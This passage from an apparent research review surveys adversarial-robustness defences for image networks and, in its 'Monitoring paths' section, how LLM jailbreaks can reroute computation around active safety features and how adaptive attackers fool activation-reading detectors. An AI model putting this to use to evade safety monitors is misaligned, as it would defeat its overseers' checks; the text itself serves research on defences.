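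Defences that act directly on the activations have fared similarly on RobustBench. One from 2019 restricted the network's hidden space so that each class would have its own well-separated region of representations. Its accuracy is 89.2% on clean images but 0.28% under AutoAttack. Another, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. Its accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a stronger combination of attacks.

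Perturbing hidden layers during training has worked better. This method alters internal activations as well as images, to help later layers learn to tolerate the errors they receive. RobustBench lists a 2019 network trained this way at 49.1%, about five points above the network with the same architecture trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. But TRADES, also from 2019, reached 53.1% with that architecture without perturbing any hidden layer.

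More recent methods add a stabilising component to a network that is already robust. MeanSparse, for example, sets activations that are close to their average to exactly that average, on the reasoning that small deviations from the average contain little of the picture's content but much of the perturbation.

Suppose an activation averages 0.5, and the component gives the same output for any value within 0.1 of that average. An attack that moves the activation from 0.5 to 0.56 then has no effect. The gradient is also zero throughout this range, so PGD can't use it to find that moving the activation to 0.61 would change the output. An adaptive attack can replace the flat section with a smooth curve when calculating the gradient, then test the resulting input on the real network.

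The table shows how MeanSparse and a neural ODE, a component designed to return disturbed activations to a stable point, performed under stronger attacks. The CIFAR-100 figures come from a separate RobustBench ranking.

| Added component | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack | Original network without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, best CIFAR-10 network | 75.3% | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse, another CIFAR-10 network | 72.1% | 68.9% | 71.1% |
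| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 42.3% | 42.7% |
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 71.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |

In all four cases, the component seemed to help under AutoAttack, but under the strongest known attack the network with the component did slightly worse than the original. The differences of less than a point may mean nothing, since different attacks produced the two figures, but none of the gains held up under the strongest attack. The higher figures are still cited, and Bunzel's July 2026 comparison gives 75.28% as the accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 network.

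*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) combines changes to the activations with adversarial training, and reports consistent gains in robustness with a modest loss of clean accuracy. A similar method in its comparison kept between 48% and 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks. RobustBench lists 58.0% for a network with the same architecture, no extra training images and no component that changes the activations. The details of adversarial training therefore seem to matter at least as much as changes to the activations.

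### Giving features more room

If interference between overlapping features causes adversarial examples, a network with more dimensions for its features should be more robust. Stevinson and colleagues found support for this in toy networks, where attacks failed completely once every class had its own dimension. They also tried protecting a single class by forcing its direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the protected class's inputs. So it may be possible to protect a few important features without removing all the overlap, though an attacker can still exploit the overlap that remains.

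The weight decay experiment shows how a network can end up using fewer dimensions even when its layers stay the same width. For each strength of weight decay, the table gives the number of dimensions that account for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the correlation between an attack's predicted and actual side effects.

| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
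| Effective dimensions, out of 384 | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The largest jump in the correlation came when the number of dimensions fell from ten to nine. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and ten directions can't all be perpendicular in fewer than ten dimensions, so this is where we would expect the jump if the theory were right. One step in one series is weak evidence, though, especially since the 95% threshold is arbitrary.

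Stevinson and colleagues warn that standard regularisation may accidentally create vulnerabilities. Their table shows that overlaps predict an attack's side effects better when the network uses fewer dimensions. It contains no figures for accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show that using less weight decay would make a network more robust. In their other transformers, widening the layer before the scores greatly reduced the overlaps but hardly changed accuracy under attack.

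No method yet removes superposition from a large model, probably because the model would have to be far larger. Llama 3 8B, an example used by Stevinson and colleagues, is a language model that computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from vectors with 4,096 dimensions. Giving each token its own dimension would make the vectors about 31 times as long, and a weight matrix that turns one such vector into another would have nearly 1,000 (about 31²) times as many entries.

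Tokens are also easy to count, but Stevinson and colleagues cite evidence of superposition in the MLPs and attention heads as well, where nobody has a complete list of the features. Without one, researchers can't give each feature its own dimension or check that none overlap. Sparse autoencoders can separate some of the features for study, but the model still computes with the overlapping ones. Extra width may not help either if training leaves it unused, as in the transformer that used 29 of its 384 dimensions.

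Adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models, but its effect on larger networks varies. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, May 2026) compares the internal features of a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used blurred and noisy photographs rather than attacked ones, so the study does not test the effect of adversarial training.

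Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to 75.3%. The model also reached the correct class in an earlier layer. But training on blur did not help with noisy photographs, or vice versa.

Gao and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the next-to-last transformer layer of each model and measured how similar the active features were for a photograph and its blurred copy. The similarities were nearly the same before and after fine-tuning. They infer that fine-tuning improved accuracy without fundamentally changing the representations.

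This inference is weaker than it seems, because each similarity compares two versions of a photograph within one model, and two models with quite different features could produce the same pattern of similarities. The study also did not measure how much feature directions overlap. It suggests that a model can learn to handle blur without a large change in one late layer, but it is not evidence about how training against PGD affects superposition.

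### Monitoring paths

Wagle and colleagues recommend that defenders monitor the paths a computation takes as well as which features are active. If a jailbreak leaves a model's safety features active but cuts their influence on the answer, a monitor that checks only those features will miss it. They also suggest strengthening the normal paths during safety training. Both are proposals for future work, and nobody has yet demonstrated a working defence based on them.

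Wagle and colleagues write in their abstract that targeted interventions improve the model's robustness. But the only interventions they report removed individual features, not paths, and all of them failed.

A practical monitor would also need a different measure. The rerouting score compares a jailbreak with a matching harmless prompt, but a deployed chatbot receives only one prompt at a time. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem in image networks by comparing each path with a typical path for the predicted class. It is less clear what a typical path would be for an open-ended request to a chatbot.

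Wagle and colleagues describe another possible warning sign, the number of forks in the graph. A fork is a place where one feature influences two others. The four successful jailbreaks added 67.5 forks on average, though one raised the count from 0 to 112 and another only from 2 to 6. Wagle and colleagues suggest that forks create parallel paths around a safety check. But a prompt that activates more features will usually create more forks. Their main test also had no harmless prompts with similar changes of subject, so it can't show how often a monitor would raise a false alarm.

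Simpler detectors that read a network's internal activations have often failed against adaptive attackers, who can search for inputs that fool both the model and the detector.

### One defence, several explanations

| View | Recommended defence | Best evidence for the defence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle patterns | Adversarial training | 74% to 75% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on ImageNet under AutoAttack | Lower clean accuracy, and slow gains from more computing power |
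| Distorted representations | Clean or stabilise activations | Modest gains for networks trained against perturbed hidden layers | Gains from added components disappeared under stronger attacks |
| Overlapping features | Give features more dimensions | No successful attacks on toy networks with one dimension per class | Little benefit in image transformers, and no method for large models |
| Rerouted computation | Monitor paths | Rerouting correlated with success in 30 jailbreak attempts, four of them successful | No demonstrated defence |

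Every view can explain why adversarial training works, so the table doesn't show that the brittle-pattern view has won. If adversarial examples distort representations, training may teach the early layers to damp the perturbation before it grows. On the superposition account, the network drops features that are easy to reverse, which leaves less interference for an attacker to use. On the rerouting account, training closes the paths that a small perturbation could open. Salvatore and colleagues give a geometric explanation, in which training shrinks the vast regions of images that the network assigns to each class.

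Bayes' rule shows how little the success of a defence says about such a choice. For two theories A and B,

odds of A over B, given success = earlier odds × P(success | A) ÷ P(success | B)

Adversarial training directly lowers the loss on attacked images, whatever made that loss high. Success is therefore likely under all of the theories, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and observing success barely changes the odds. If success were 90% likely under A and 80% likely under B, even odds would become only 9 to 8 in favour of A.

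A defence can work without any theory of what goes wrong. Some networks come with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer on a given image, whether adversarial examples come from brittle patterns, interference or anything else. RobustBench includes one whose proofs cover 32.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but its accuracy on unperturbed images is only 44.7%.

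Failed defences need to be interpreted with the same care, because a defence can fail even when it is based on a correct account of how attacks work. The attacks on MeanSparse show that an attacker can get past one way of stabilising activations, but not that attacks leave the representation undamaged.

Perturbations that look like the target class can also be a misleading sign of robustness. The perturbations that fool robust networks often have this resemblance, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan took it as a sign that their layer vote was robust. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that some of the perturbations against the layer vote were recognisable, but broke the defence anyway. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that even a network that is really robust has not necessarily learned to see as people do. It bases this on a study of adversarially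 trained ImageNet classifiers, all of which had trained against attacks with a budget of 4/255.
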